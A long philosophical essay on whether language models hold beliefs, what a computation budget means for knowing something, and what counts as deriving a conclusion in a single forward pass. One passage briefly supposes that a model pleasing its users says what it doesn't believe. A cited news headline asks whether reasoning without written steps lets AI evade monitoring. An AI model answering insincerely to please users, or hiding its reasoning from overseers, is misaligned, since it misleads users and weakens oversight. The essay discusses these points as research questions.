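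The objection is stronger for language models than this reply suggests. The dispositional account, like quasi-belief, treats the model that remembered "radon" from a trivia page the same way as the one that worked it out using the atomic number 86, so long as they behave alike. A representationalist can say that the first model stores the conclusion and the second derives it.

Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could test such a claim in people, because response times and brain activity depend on too many other things. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, expect the question of belief to be easier for representationalists to settle in models, because researchers can inspect a model's internal activity directly. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, disagree. They consider the methods for reading beliefs from a model's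 internals too fragile and would start from its behavior.

### A correct answer the first time anyone asks

Suppose a model is asked the Tesla question for the first time and immediately replies "radon". If believing requires a stored representation of the answer, the model believed it beforehand only if its weights stored the pairing, as they would after training on the trivia page. If being able to derive the answer quickly is enough, a model that derived it through the intermediate step 86 also believed it beforehand, because it needed only one pass. Audi's distinction doesn't settle whether the model had a belief or only a disposition to believe, since either would have produced the same reply. For Schwitzgebel, answering a direct question correctly is only one of the many dispositions that make up a belief.

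Stronger evidence would come from a task that requires the conclusion but doesn't ask for it. The radon example works badly here because its conclusion has almost no uses. Any task that needs the element whose number is Tesla's age at death has already raised the question. A more useful consequence is that Tesla, who died in 1943, was not alive in 1950. An experimenter could ask a model to name famous inventors whom a New York reporter might have interviewed in 1950. A single answer without Tesla would be little evidence, since there were plenty of other inventors. But if the model regularly named him for 1940 and never for 1950, it would be relying on a consequence that nobody had asked about. The teacher's outing would make a similar test. A model that believes 112 is not divisible by 3 should not propose equal teams of three, though it might well propose teams of four or seven.

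Schwitzgebel includes this kind of reliance among the conditions under which a model could count as believing *p*. The model should often produce *p*, or text that fits *p*, when someone asks only about *q* and *p* supports an inference to *q*. Passing such a test would not show that the conclusion was in the model before the task began. The model may have worked out that Tesla was dead by 1950 only while answering the question about that year, and Cynthia may have compared her few bottles with her 200 guests only when she started planning. This doesn't matter on the dispositional account, because being ready to use a conclusion wherever it is relevant is a large part of believing it. A representationalist would have to look inside the model to find out whether the conclusion was stored.

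Working something out usually changes what a person believes afterwards. Once the teacher has found the leftover pupil, she believes that 112 is not divisible by 3, and she may remember it on the next outing. A model with fixed weights can use an earlier answer that is still in the text of the conversation, but it starts a new conversation in the state it was in before anyone asked. If it merely had a disposition to believe that the answer is radon, it will start each new conversation with only that disposition, unless it is trained further or a separate memory puts old answers back into its input.

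There is some evidence that models act in line with the beliefs they state. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether beliefs elicited from a model predict its decisions, and concludes that attributing beliefs to models can be a useful abstraction. The tests used single decisions, and the paper leaves longer tasks for later work. It also concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

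### Whether models believe anything

Wilder observes in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that some people find it almost obvious that models have beliefs, while others suspect that attributing beliefs to them is a category error.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs the models have are about the statistics of tokens. A person who answers a question about a place has thoughts about the place, and nothing comparable happens in a model. If this is right, the model that answers "radon" believes at most that "radon" is a likely next word. It also has no belief about Tesla's age from which the conclusion could follow.

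Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it. Their main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. In another test, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and the model played those games just as well. This is good evidence that prediction can produce representations of something other than word frequencies. But an Othello board is far simpler than the world, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves hold that representations alone don't amount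 to beliefs.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Models can adjust their answers to examples and corrections within a conversation, which Goldstein and Levinstein take to be enough for active beliefs. But the weights don't respond to a user's evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that, by Helton's standard, what the weights hold may not be belief, even though it guides the model's answers. In that case, a model believes neither "radon" nor "86" before the conversation starts, regardless of which is stored and which is derived.

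Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat. Many philosophers think that beliefs and desires require each other. Stalnaker defines believing *p* as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if *p* and one's other beliefs were true. If slightly rewording a prompt changes what a model does, it is hard to find any desire that its actions serve. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent, much as Chalmers thinks, in which case no agent believed the answer before the conversation began. Or perhaps the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, that explains its changing answers, and it sometimes says what it doesn't believe. Neither reply has much direct evidence yet.

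The case for belief is better for models that work as agents. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, writes and tests the code, and tries again when something fails, and it is natural to say that it believes a certain file contains the error. Yet its goals come from the user's instructions, and in many systems it keeps nothing from one session to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations, but that the evidence on beliefs and desires is inconclusive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion after going through dispositional, interpretationist and representational theories, arguing that almost all of them suggest that language agents can have beliefs.

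Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is part of believing, so a system without it could at best be an in-between case. For practical purposes, he proposes the term *belief\**, which leaves experience out. It resembles Chalmers's quasi-belief but has stricter conditions. A model has the belief\* that *p* if it relies on *p* where relevant, consistently affirms *p*, rarely denies *p* or anything that plainly follows from it, and sticks to *p* unless it gets new evidence. In early 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models did not generally meet these conditions, though they came close for common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

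Newer models are steadier, at least about fundamental matters. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to manipulate models in conversation into giving up basic commitments. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted in all five domains tested. This is evidence of stability, but a model can hold firmly to what it has learned and still be slow to draw conclusions from it.

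Schwitzgebel also requires that the model commonly produce, or move towards, any conclusion that matters to its answer and follows straightforwardly from *p* and its other beliefs\*. The polonium model does not do this. Whether that counts against crediting it with the belief\* that Tesla died at 86 depends on whether the step to radon is straightforward for a model with only a single pass.

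## How much computation an answer may take and still count as known

The factors of 391 follow from the rules of arithmetic. One can find them by trying the primes in order until one divides 391 exactly. The primes from 2 to 13 all leave a remainder, and 17 goes in exactly 23 times. This takes a minute or so by hand. The factors of a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes follow just as surely, but there are about 10²⁹⁷ primes of up to 300 digits to try. Far better methods exist, but no published method would finish within a lifetime on present computers.

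It seems fairly natural to say that someone who can divide knows the factors of 391, or as good as knows them, and absurd to say this about the longer number. One explanation is that an agent knows a consequence if it can produce it within a stated limit on time, steps or memory. Whether the step to radon is straightforward for a model with a single pass then depends on how much computation the step takes and how much one pass provides.

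### Feasible inferences and algorithms

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) how much computation a stricter standard would require. A truth table can show whether a set of beliefs is consistent, but it has one line for every combination of true and false, so 138 independent beliefs need 2¹³⁸ lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would still be running, and people have far more than 138 beliefs. Faster methods exist, but no known method is fast in every case.

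Cherniak concluded that a believer has to make only some of the inferences that would be useful to it. Specifying which ones requires a theory of feasible inferences, which ranks inferences by how hard they are for that kind of creature. Someone who failed to make even the easiest would hardly count as having the beliefs. The ranking is an empirical fact about the creature, so a language model's may differ from ours. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when it had to answer without written steps, had a roughly even chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take people 15 minutes. On KenKen puzzles, number grids with arithmetical clues, it had an even chance only on those that take people about half a minute.

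Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi made computation part of the definition of knowledge in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). Their agent has some data and an algorithm, A, which takes a sentence and the data and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The agent algorithmically knows *p* if A(*p*, data) = "yes". An agent whose algorithm always returned "yes" would count as knowing everything, so they also define a sound algorithm, which returns "yes" only if the data rule out every possibility in which *p* is false. The definition has no time limit, but we can easily add one by counting any run of more than *b* steps as "?".

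For a language model, the data are the weights and the prompt. One algorithm is a single forward pass, and another lets the model write up to a thousand tokens before answering. If the polonium model answers correctly only if it can first write a line, it algorithmically knows that the answer is radon under the second algorithm but not under the first, although its data are the same.

A yes-or-no question can already contain the hard part of the work. Anyone who can do long division could confirm that a given prime divides the 600-digit number, so by this definition they algorithmically know that it does, even though they have no hope of finding that prime. A computation budget therefore has to be set for a particular question, and "What are the factors?" is a different question from "Are these the factors?"

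The computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws on computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to answer a question grows as the question gets longer. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² small multiplications, while factoring an *n*-digit number by trying every possible divisor can take about 10^(*n*/2) divisions. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*².

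In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson explains what it is to know a number in terms of efficient computation. The largest known prime at the time was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, so "the first prime after that" also picks out exactly one number, but nobody would have said they knew it. Aaronson attributes the difference to there being an efficient method for writing out the digits of the first number and no method that anyone has proved efficient for the second. He explains the failure of logical omniscience similarly, since getting from axioms to theorems takes computation that people may be unable to carry out.

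An argument about how computation grows with input size applies to whole families of questions. For any single number, however long, there is a short, fast program that prints its factors because it already contains them. So a computation budget means little for one number unless we specify which program has to meet it and where that program got its information.

### What an algorithm can extract from a model

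That problem is acute for a notion of knowledge designed for language models. In *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, Hongler and Emil (2025) call what a model reliably answers its explicit knowledge. For example, a model that has to give the number of legs on an ant will usually say six. A model's implicit knowledge is every answer that an algorithm could compute from the model's probabilities.

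If there is no limit on computation, a model's implicit knowledge includes a great deal. Suppose a model can recognise when someone has correctly coloured a network of points with three colours, so that no two connected points match. An algorithm could try every colouring until the model accepts one, so the model would implicitly know the solution. A network of 100 points has 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Likewise, a model that can only tell legal chess moves from illegal ones would implicitly know how to play perfectly, since an algorithm could use it to search every possible continuation.

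Hongler and Emil call the range of such questions absurdly large and advise against pursuing some of them, such as breaking cryptographic codes. But as an account of knowledge, the definition brings back logical omniscience for everything a computer could ever work out. Every model would implicitly know the factors of the 600-digit number, because the algorithm can find them without using the model's probabilities.

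A later paper adds a fixed computation budget. Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, give the example of the probability that a model assigns to a whole sentence *x* = *x*₁, …, *x*_T after a context *c*:

log P(*x* | *c*) = Σₜ log P(*x*ₜ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

A program with access to the model's probabilities can find the total just by adding up the terms, but the model generally can't report it. A user can't easily estimate it by collecting answers either. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a probability of one in ten, the model will produce that sentence about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

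The same access allows a test of what a model treats as true. Hongler and colleagues compare how probable a statement *s* is after two different introductions:

Δ(*s*) = log P(*s* | "The following statement is true:") − log P(*s* | "The following statement is false:")

If Δ is positive, the program classifies *s* as true. Someone could calculate Δ for 118 statements, each naming a different element as the answer to the Tesla question. Suppose radon had the highest Δ, even though the model still answers "polonium" when a user asks. This procedure takes little computation and produces the correct answer, but does the credit belong to the model or to the algorithm?

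Aaronson discusses a similar problem. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall could count as playing chess, given a suitable scheme for translating positions into movements of water and back. Aaronson proposes checking whether a chess program that consults the waterfall does any better than one that doesn't. If it does no better, the translation scheme is doing all the computation.

The check also works for language models. In the colouring example, a few lines of code could replace the model, since checking a colouring is easy, so the credit belongs to the search. In the example with 118 elements, the algorithm contains a list of elements but nothing about Tesla. If the model had never encountered Tesla, radon would come first only by luck, so the credit belongs to the model.

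In a mixed case, a program asks the model for Tesla's age at death, then puts the reply into a second question asking which element has that atomic number. Both facts come from the model, but the programmer supplied the plan for combining them. It seems right to say that the model had the premises and that the model and program together derived the conclusion. When a model reasons in writing, by contrast, the surrounding program only adds each token to the text and runs the model again. Hongler and Emil allow that a conclusion reached this way could count as either explicit or implicit knowledge. The conclusion is the model's own by Aaronson's check, because the surrounding program would be the same for any question.

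A budget cannot replace this check. Finding 17 and 23 without any model fits into almost any budget.

### What fits into a single pass

The model's design limits how much computation it can do in a single pass. Layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be. Within a layer, however, the model can do many things in parallel. This makes long chains harder than large amounts of independent work. Consistent with this, models in Greenblatt's experiments were better at adding up the answers to several separate questions than at chaining the same number of hops.

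Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved a limit for a single layer in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). The prompt contains two tables, for instance one from people to ages and one from ages to elements, and the layer has to combine them. Let each table have *n* entries. Let the layer have *H* heads, which are the parts that fetch information from other tokens, and represent each token by *d* numbers of *p* bits each. If

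*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log *n*,

the layer must get some questions wrong. It has to fetch from the second table before it has found out from the first which entry it needs, and it can't carry the whole table along. But with 64 heads, 8,192 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, the condition holds only for tables with more than about 450,000 entries. Real models also have many layers, and later ones can use what earlier ones found.

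The best-known result for models with any fixed number of layers is in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. They let the input grow without limit and assume that the model's numbers have only about as many bits as the logarithm of the input's length. Under these assumptions, a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Multiplication is in this class, so one pass is enough in principle to check that 17 × 23 = 391, or the factors of a much longer number.

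A model with a fixed number of layers probably can't follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles, because the chain of dependent steps seems to have to grow with the number of shuffles. This conclusion rests on a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept but have not proved. The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out that a model with enough layers could follow 20 shuffles. It gives even less reason to doubt that a model could answer the Tesla question.

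Written reasoning removes the limit on depth, because each written step enters the model again at the first layer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how the gain depends on the number of written tokens. If that number may grow in proportion to the input's length, a model with the right weights can follow the cups. If it may grow as some fixed power of the length, such models can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently. These results show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and a model gains only if it uses what it writes. Even the larger number of tokens may not help with the 600-digit number, since nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to factor such numbers.

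### More computation without more information

Filler tokens increase the computation budget in a different way. If the numbers from 1 to 300 follow the question in the prompt, every layer also processes those tokens, which lets the model do more work in parallel before it answers. The number of sequential steps available stays the same, because information computed at a filler token in layer 40 can reach the answer only in layer 41 or later.

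In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small models to solve two artificial problems with rows of dots in place of reasoning. The models needed the dots to solve the problems, but learned to use them only with carefully designed training. More recent models benefit from filler text without, as far as outsiders know, being trained to use it. In Greenblatt's results from January 2026, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions.

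Another of Greenblatt's questions asked for the element whose atomic number is the mathematician Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76 and a cube has six faces, so the answer is element 82, lead. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 20% of the time without filler tokens and 80% of the time with them.

One doubt is that Gemini 3 Pro may have used written reasoning, which nobody can fully switch off. Greenblatt counted every reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but concedes a small chance that some reasoning went unreported. This doubt does not apply to Claude Opus 4, which improved from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions. Another doubt is that filler tokens may work by changing how the model treats the prompt. Repeating the question, for example, helps about as much as counting, and might simply make the question clearer. But for the models in which Greenblatt varied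 the amount of filler, scores rose smoothly with it, as one would expect if the extra computation was responsible.

A list of numbers contains nothing about Euler or lead, and adding it does not change the weights. It is more natural, then, to say that Gemini 3 Pro could usually produce the answer within the larger budget but usually not within the smaller one. Saying that it did not know the answer before would imply that it learned some chemistry by counting to 300. More filler does not always help. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems without filler tokens or written steps, and 500 filler tokens added about 12 percentage points, but 1,000 did no better than 500.

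Language models have become able to do more in a single pass. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without written working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, up from at most 6 minutes for the models it had tested before. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model takes. OpenAI found in November 2026 that better pretraining helps, and some changes to a model's architecture also help.

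One such change may be recurrent depth, which runs information through the same block of layers several times. The news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra works this way, according to Reece's *Astra* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation in current leading models, including Astra, is still less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. If the number of repetitions is fixed, the depth is fixed too, and Merrill and Sabharwal's limit still applies.

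### Whether the budget is arbitrary

Any particular limit on computation looks arbitrary. If a minute is short enough for someone to count as knowing the factors of 391, why not two minutes, or a year? If the limit is in seconds, running a model on a faster chip would give it new knowledge even though it had learned nothing.

Requiring only that each step be easy doesn't help, because a chain of easy steps can lead to a very hard theorem, as Bjerring and Tang object. The limit has to apply to the total computation needed to reach the answer from what the agent has stored. But then some conclusion will count as known while an obvious consequence of it, which takes slightly more computation, will not.

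A good reply is that a claim to knowledge of this kind should always name its budget. A person can know the factors of 391 within a minute and not within a second, and there is no further question of which budget is the real one. Let K*_b_ p* mean that an agent can produce *p* within *b* steps. In place of the distribution axiom, which led to omniscience, one could then have a rule about costs:

If K*_b_ p* and K*_c_*(*p* → *q*), then K*_b+c+d_ q*,

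where *d* is the cost of putting the two results together. Costs add up along a proof, so a fixed budget never stretches to all the consequences. The obvious consequence just outside the budget is no longer a puzzle either, because it lies inside a slightly larger one. However, the rule assumes that the agent can bring its results together. The polonium model can produce each premise in one pass, but if it may not write anything down, no number of separate passes will bring them together.

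To say what a language model knows, one has to specify how many steps it may take, whether the prompt contains filler tokens, whether the model may write or use a calculator, and how often it has to be right. "Gemini 3 Pro knows that the answer is lead" is a poor summary when the model gives that answer 20% of the time under one condition and 80% under another. In everyday talk, the purpose usually makes such conditions clear. A pilot needs an answer in seconds, while someone breaking a code may have a year, so they can disagree about what a model knows without either being wrong.

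Even with a stated budget, the standard tests only what an agent can do once someone asks. By this standard, the teacher with 112 pupils knew that they could not form equal teams of three, because she could have answered within two seconds if asked, yet she planned the outing as if they could. The ability to produce an answer within a budget is therefore closer to Audi's disposition to believe than to a belief that already guides what an agent does. Meeting a small budget also does not show that an agent worked anything out, since recalling a memorized answer takes little computation.

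## What counts as having derived a conclusion

A definition of derivation has to cover how the conclusion came about. Suppose one child has memorised that 7 × 8 = 56, while another quickly adds up seven eights. Both give the right answer in about the same time, but only the second has derived it. Philosophers call the process that takes a thinker from some beliefs to another "inference", and distinguish it from the logical relation between the statements.

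### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) starts with someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Reaching the conclusion after the premises isn't enough to make this an inference, since thoughts often follow one another without any inference. It also isn't enough for the premises to cause the conclusion. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Aline, drops his coffee as a result, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other.

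To rule out the detour through the coffee as the explanation, Boghossian adds the example of a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, and does so because of its content, but the connection is still an association rather than an inference.

According to Boghossian, the depressive does not *take* the first thought to support the second. Under the taking condition, a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. They may be wrong about the support, so bad reasoning still counts as reasoning.

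The condition would explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person can't see that without going through the proof. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, imagines a creature wired to go straight from the axioms to the theorem. The creature always reaches a truth, but Boghossian denies that it infers anything, because it does not approve the step and act on that approval. He thinks this matters because we hold people responsible for how they reason, but not for what one thought happens to remind them of.

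A language model in a single pass looks much like the wired creature. Training has fixed the weights, and nothing obvious in the pass corresponds to approving a step from 86 to radon. Written reasoning seems a better candidate for derivation, since a model can write "Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon", and Boghossian regards words like "so" as signs that a thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion. But a model can learn from human text where "so" belongs, and may write it before a conclusion it reached in some other way.

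### The tortoise's objection

The obvious way to take premises to support a conclusion is to believe that they do. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that this leads to trouble. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has a tortoise accept two premises about a triangle:

- (A) If two things each equal a third thing, they equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle each equal some third thing.

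The tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal, and challenges Achilles to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees, but points out that someone could accept A, B and C and still fail to see that Z follows. Achilles therefore adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he is still writing down premises of this kind, and the tortoise has not accepted Z.

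The same would happen with a model that had the facts about Tesla and radon but couldn't combine them. A questioner could add to the prompt, "If Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, then the answer is radon." That might help in practice, but it is another premise, which the model still has to apply. At some point, any system that infers has to draw a conclusion without first consulting a statement that permits it.

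Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, turns this into an argument against the taking condition. Suppose the thinker has a state that registers that the premises support the conclusion, and this state controls the step. If the state is general, and registers that all steps of a certain form are in order, the thinker has to recognise that this step has that form and infer that it is in order. If the state concerns only this step, the thinker needs a new one for each of the endlessly many inferences it can make, and could get them only by inferring them from something more general. Either way, every inference requires an earlier one. Making the states unconscious doesn't help, because an unconscious system can't complete an infinite series of tasks either.

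Wright sees one way out, which is that a state might control a step in accordance with its content without the thinker ever processing that content. But then some rational steps occur without any taking, and there is no good reason to deny that ordinary inferences are among them. So Wright would drop the condition and say that a thinker infers *q* from some premises if it accepts each of them, moves to accept *q*, and does so because it accepts them. Wright models this on action. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is a six-pack in the fridge goes to the kitchen for those reasons, and needn't consider whether they are good ones. Wright admits to having no further account of what it is to act on certain reasons and no others, so the hardest part of the problem remains unsolved.

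Boghossian has since suggested that taking is an intuition, which can guide a thinker without a further inference. A tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left seems to guide the stroke in this way. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the player must also believe that the ball is coming to the left and combine this belief with the intention, which is itself a fast, unconscious inference. Smithies also thinks the taking condition demands too much. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" has presumably inferred who is there, but has no concept of one thing supporting another. The fact that nobody holds toddlers responsible for their reasoning doesn't show that they can't infer, since they act for reasons without being held responsible for their actions.

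### Rules without endorsement

Without the taking condition, something else has to separate inference from the depressive's association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose that the core of inference is what they call a bare inferential transition. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states have parts that combine as words do in a sentence.
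2. A rule built into the system leads from states with the first structure to states with the second.
3. No other factor is responsible for the step.

A rule is built into a system if, whenever the system is in a state that fits the rule's "if" part, it produces a state that fits the "then" part, unless something like a memory limit or a head injury interferes. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise.

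The thinker doesn't have to endorse the rule either. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens, the rule that leads from *p* and *if p then q* to *q*. If the rule is built into her mind, she will keep drawing conclusions by it despite rejecting it. Most people would also be disposed to think "*p*, therefore *q*", which makes their steps *rich* inferential transitions, closer to what Boghossian wants.

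An association, by contrast, links particular thoughts whatever their structure. Suppose that you eat a banana every morning and think about breakfast every evening. After a while, the thought that you will eat a banana tomorrow may bring up the thought that you will eat something yellow. The second thought is sensible, since bananas are yellow, but it comes from habit rather than inference. Inferences and associations also change in different ways. If you learn that bananas are red and that all the yellow ones you have seen were fake, you will stop inferring "yellow" from "banana". Such evidence doesn't weaken an association, which fades only when the two thoughts repeatedly occur without each other.

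Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012) in which people read a sentence of the form *if p then q*. Flashing *p* for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to be aware of it, then primed *q*, but flashing *q* did not prime *p*. An ordinary association between the two should have worked in both directions, so the result suggests that people apply modus ponens without noticing.

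It is harder to say whether a language model makes bare inferential transitions. Its internal states are lists of numbers, and researchers disagree about whether these have parts like the words of a sentence. It can also be unclear whether the model has the second premise that an inference needs. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a thinker infers that apples are coloured from their being red only if it also has, and uses, the thought that red things are coloured. A system that simply goes from "red" to "coloured" has an association, or perhaps a built-in routine that isn't a rule of logic. A model that goes from 86 to radon might have the premise that element 86 is radon, or only a routine that leads from one to the other, and in the weights these may be the same thing.

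### Conformity, tacit knowledge and explicit rules

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies distinguished three grades of knowing a rule, a distinction that *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies to language models.

The weakest is conformity, which requires only that the system's outputs agree with the rule. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats. If all the cats in its pictures also have slitted pupils, it conforms equally well to a rule about pupils. The strongest grade is explicit representation, where the system stores a statement of the rule and retrieves it when needed, as a program with a database of rules does. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The system contains no statement of the rule, but it does contain a structure that corresponds to the rule and guides what the system does. (Tacit belief,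 as Field and Lycan use the term, is something else, a belief in a fact that one could quickly derive.)

Davies's main condition for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity, which is defined relative to a pattern in a system's inputs and outputs. For example, many questions have answers that depend on the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. A network is causally systematic relative to this pattern if a single component, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", helps produce all of those answers. A network that has memorised each question with its answer uses a separate process for each. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by intervening, even if they answer every question alike. Altering the common factor changes all the answers that depend on the tower's location, while altering one process in the memorising network changes only one answer.

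Davies also required that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs with the same meaning share some property that determines how the system processes them. He thought that neural networks fail the second requirement. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" is likely to differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no such property, nothing ensures that the same component processes both.

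Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models represent words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers, and because of this similarity, related inputs can go through the same later processing. Her evidence comes mainly from Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited an early language model, GPT-J, so that it gave a different city as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The edited model also gave the new location when the question was paraphrased, and most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if the edit had changed a causal common factor.

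The match was not perfect, though, and Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, but it seems good enough to answer Davies's general objection that networks could not have tacit knowledge at all.

But this is evidence about single facts. Budding treats the tower's location as a rule that leads from many different questions to "Paris". To derive "radon", a model also needs a rule that takes any person's age at death and finds the element with that atomic number. A model could have one common factor for Tesla's age and another for element 86, and still answer the combined question from a remembered pairing. It would then have tacit knowledge of both premises but not of how to combine them.

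### A table, a guesser and a chain

A machine could store the answer to every question that combines a person's age at death with a numbered list, such as the chemical elements or the American presidents. With 10,000 people and 50 lists, it would need 500,000 entries. Asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, it would immediately answer "radon", and it would answer every other such question correctly too. It would not have derived anything on any of these accounts, because it does not accept that Tesla died at 86 and has no rule for combining ages with lists, even though all its answers conform to one.

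The machine's search routine is a common factor in all its answers, but it doesn't correspond to the right pattern. If historians discovered that Tesla really died at 85, someone would have to correct 50 separate entries in the table, whereas a system that stored the age once would need only one correction. The answers in the table do result from derivations, but the person who compiled the table carried them out.

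It is harder to say whether a good guesser has derived its answer. Suppose a system is asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. It doesn't know his age, but it knows that many famous inventors lived to between 75 and 90 and that quiz writers like familiar elements. It narrows the options to gold, mercury, lead and radon, and picks radon. A system that guesses this way will be right much more often than one that picks at random from all 118 elements.

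The model may also have reasoned well from facts about inventors and quizzes to a likely answer, but it hasn't derived "radon" from Tesla's age. On Wright's proposal, an inference always starts from particular premises, which are the thinker's actual reasons. The question of whether a model derived its answer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which premises the model is supposed to have used. A correct answer can come from a reasonable inference and still not be evidence that the model combined the two facts in question.

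The accounts disagree about whether a model that chains two facts internally has made an inference. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done this when it went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Boghossian would presumably not count this as inference, since nothing in the model took the two facts to support the answer. Wright's proposal would count it if representing Texas amounts to accepting that Dallas is in Texas, and if this was the model's reason for answering "Austin". For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, it depends on whether the internal states have the right kind of parts.

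By Davies's standard, whether the network derived its answer depends on how it handles other cities, so tracing one example can't show that it did. The network could have one chain of components for Dallas, another for Chicago, and so on, with nothing in common. Each answer would pass through the right state, but the network would contain no more of a general rule than the table does.

### Requirements for a derivation without written steps

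None of these philosophers provides a test for what a model does in a single pass. The following three requirements are a synthesis of their accounts, and most of them would object to some part of it. A model has derived a conclusion from two premises, without writing anything down, if:

1. it represents both premises;
2. its answer depends causally on each premise, because of that premise's content;
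3. the same mechanism combines premises with other contents.

The first requirement excludes the table, the guesser, and the model that learned about Tesla and radon only from a trivia page. For the Tesla question, something in the model's activity has to represent 86 as his age, and the weights have to store the fact that element 86 is radon. It seems right to follow Davies and not require a separate statement of that fact. Although Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would require more, it is enough if the model uses the same stored item whenever it has to identify element 86, whether it reaches 86 through Tesla's age or through a sum such as 80 + 6.

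The second requirement excludes cases in which a model retrieves 86 but answers from a remembered pairing, so that the number makes no difference to the answer. It mentions content because of cases like the coffee stain, where one belief causes another in the wrong way. If an experimenter replaces the internal 86 with 79 and the model answers "gold", it was using the number, but if it answers "Paris", the experimenter may only have damaged the model. The same test applies to the other premise: a model that came to hold that element 86 is astatine should answer "astatine".

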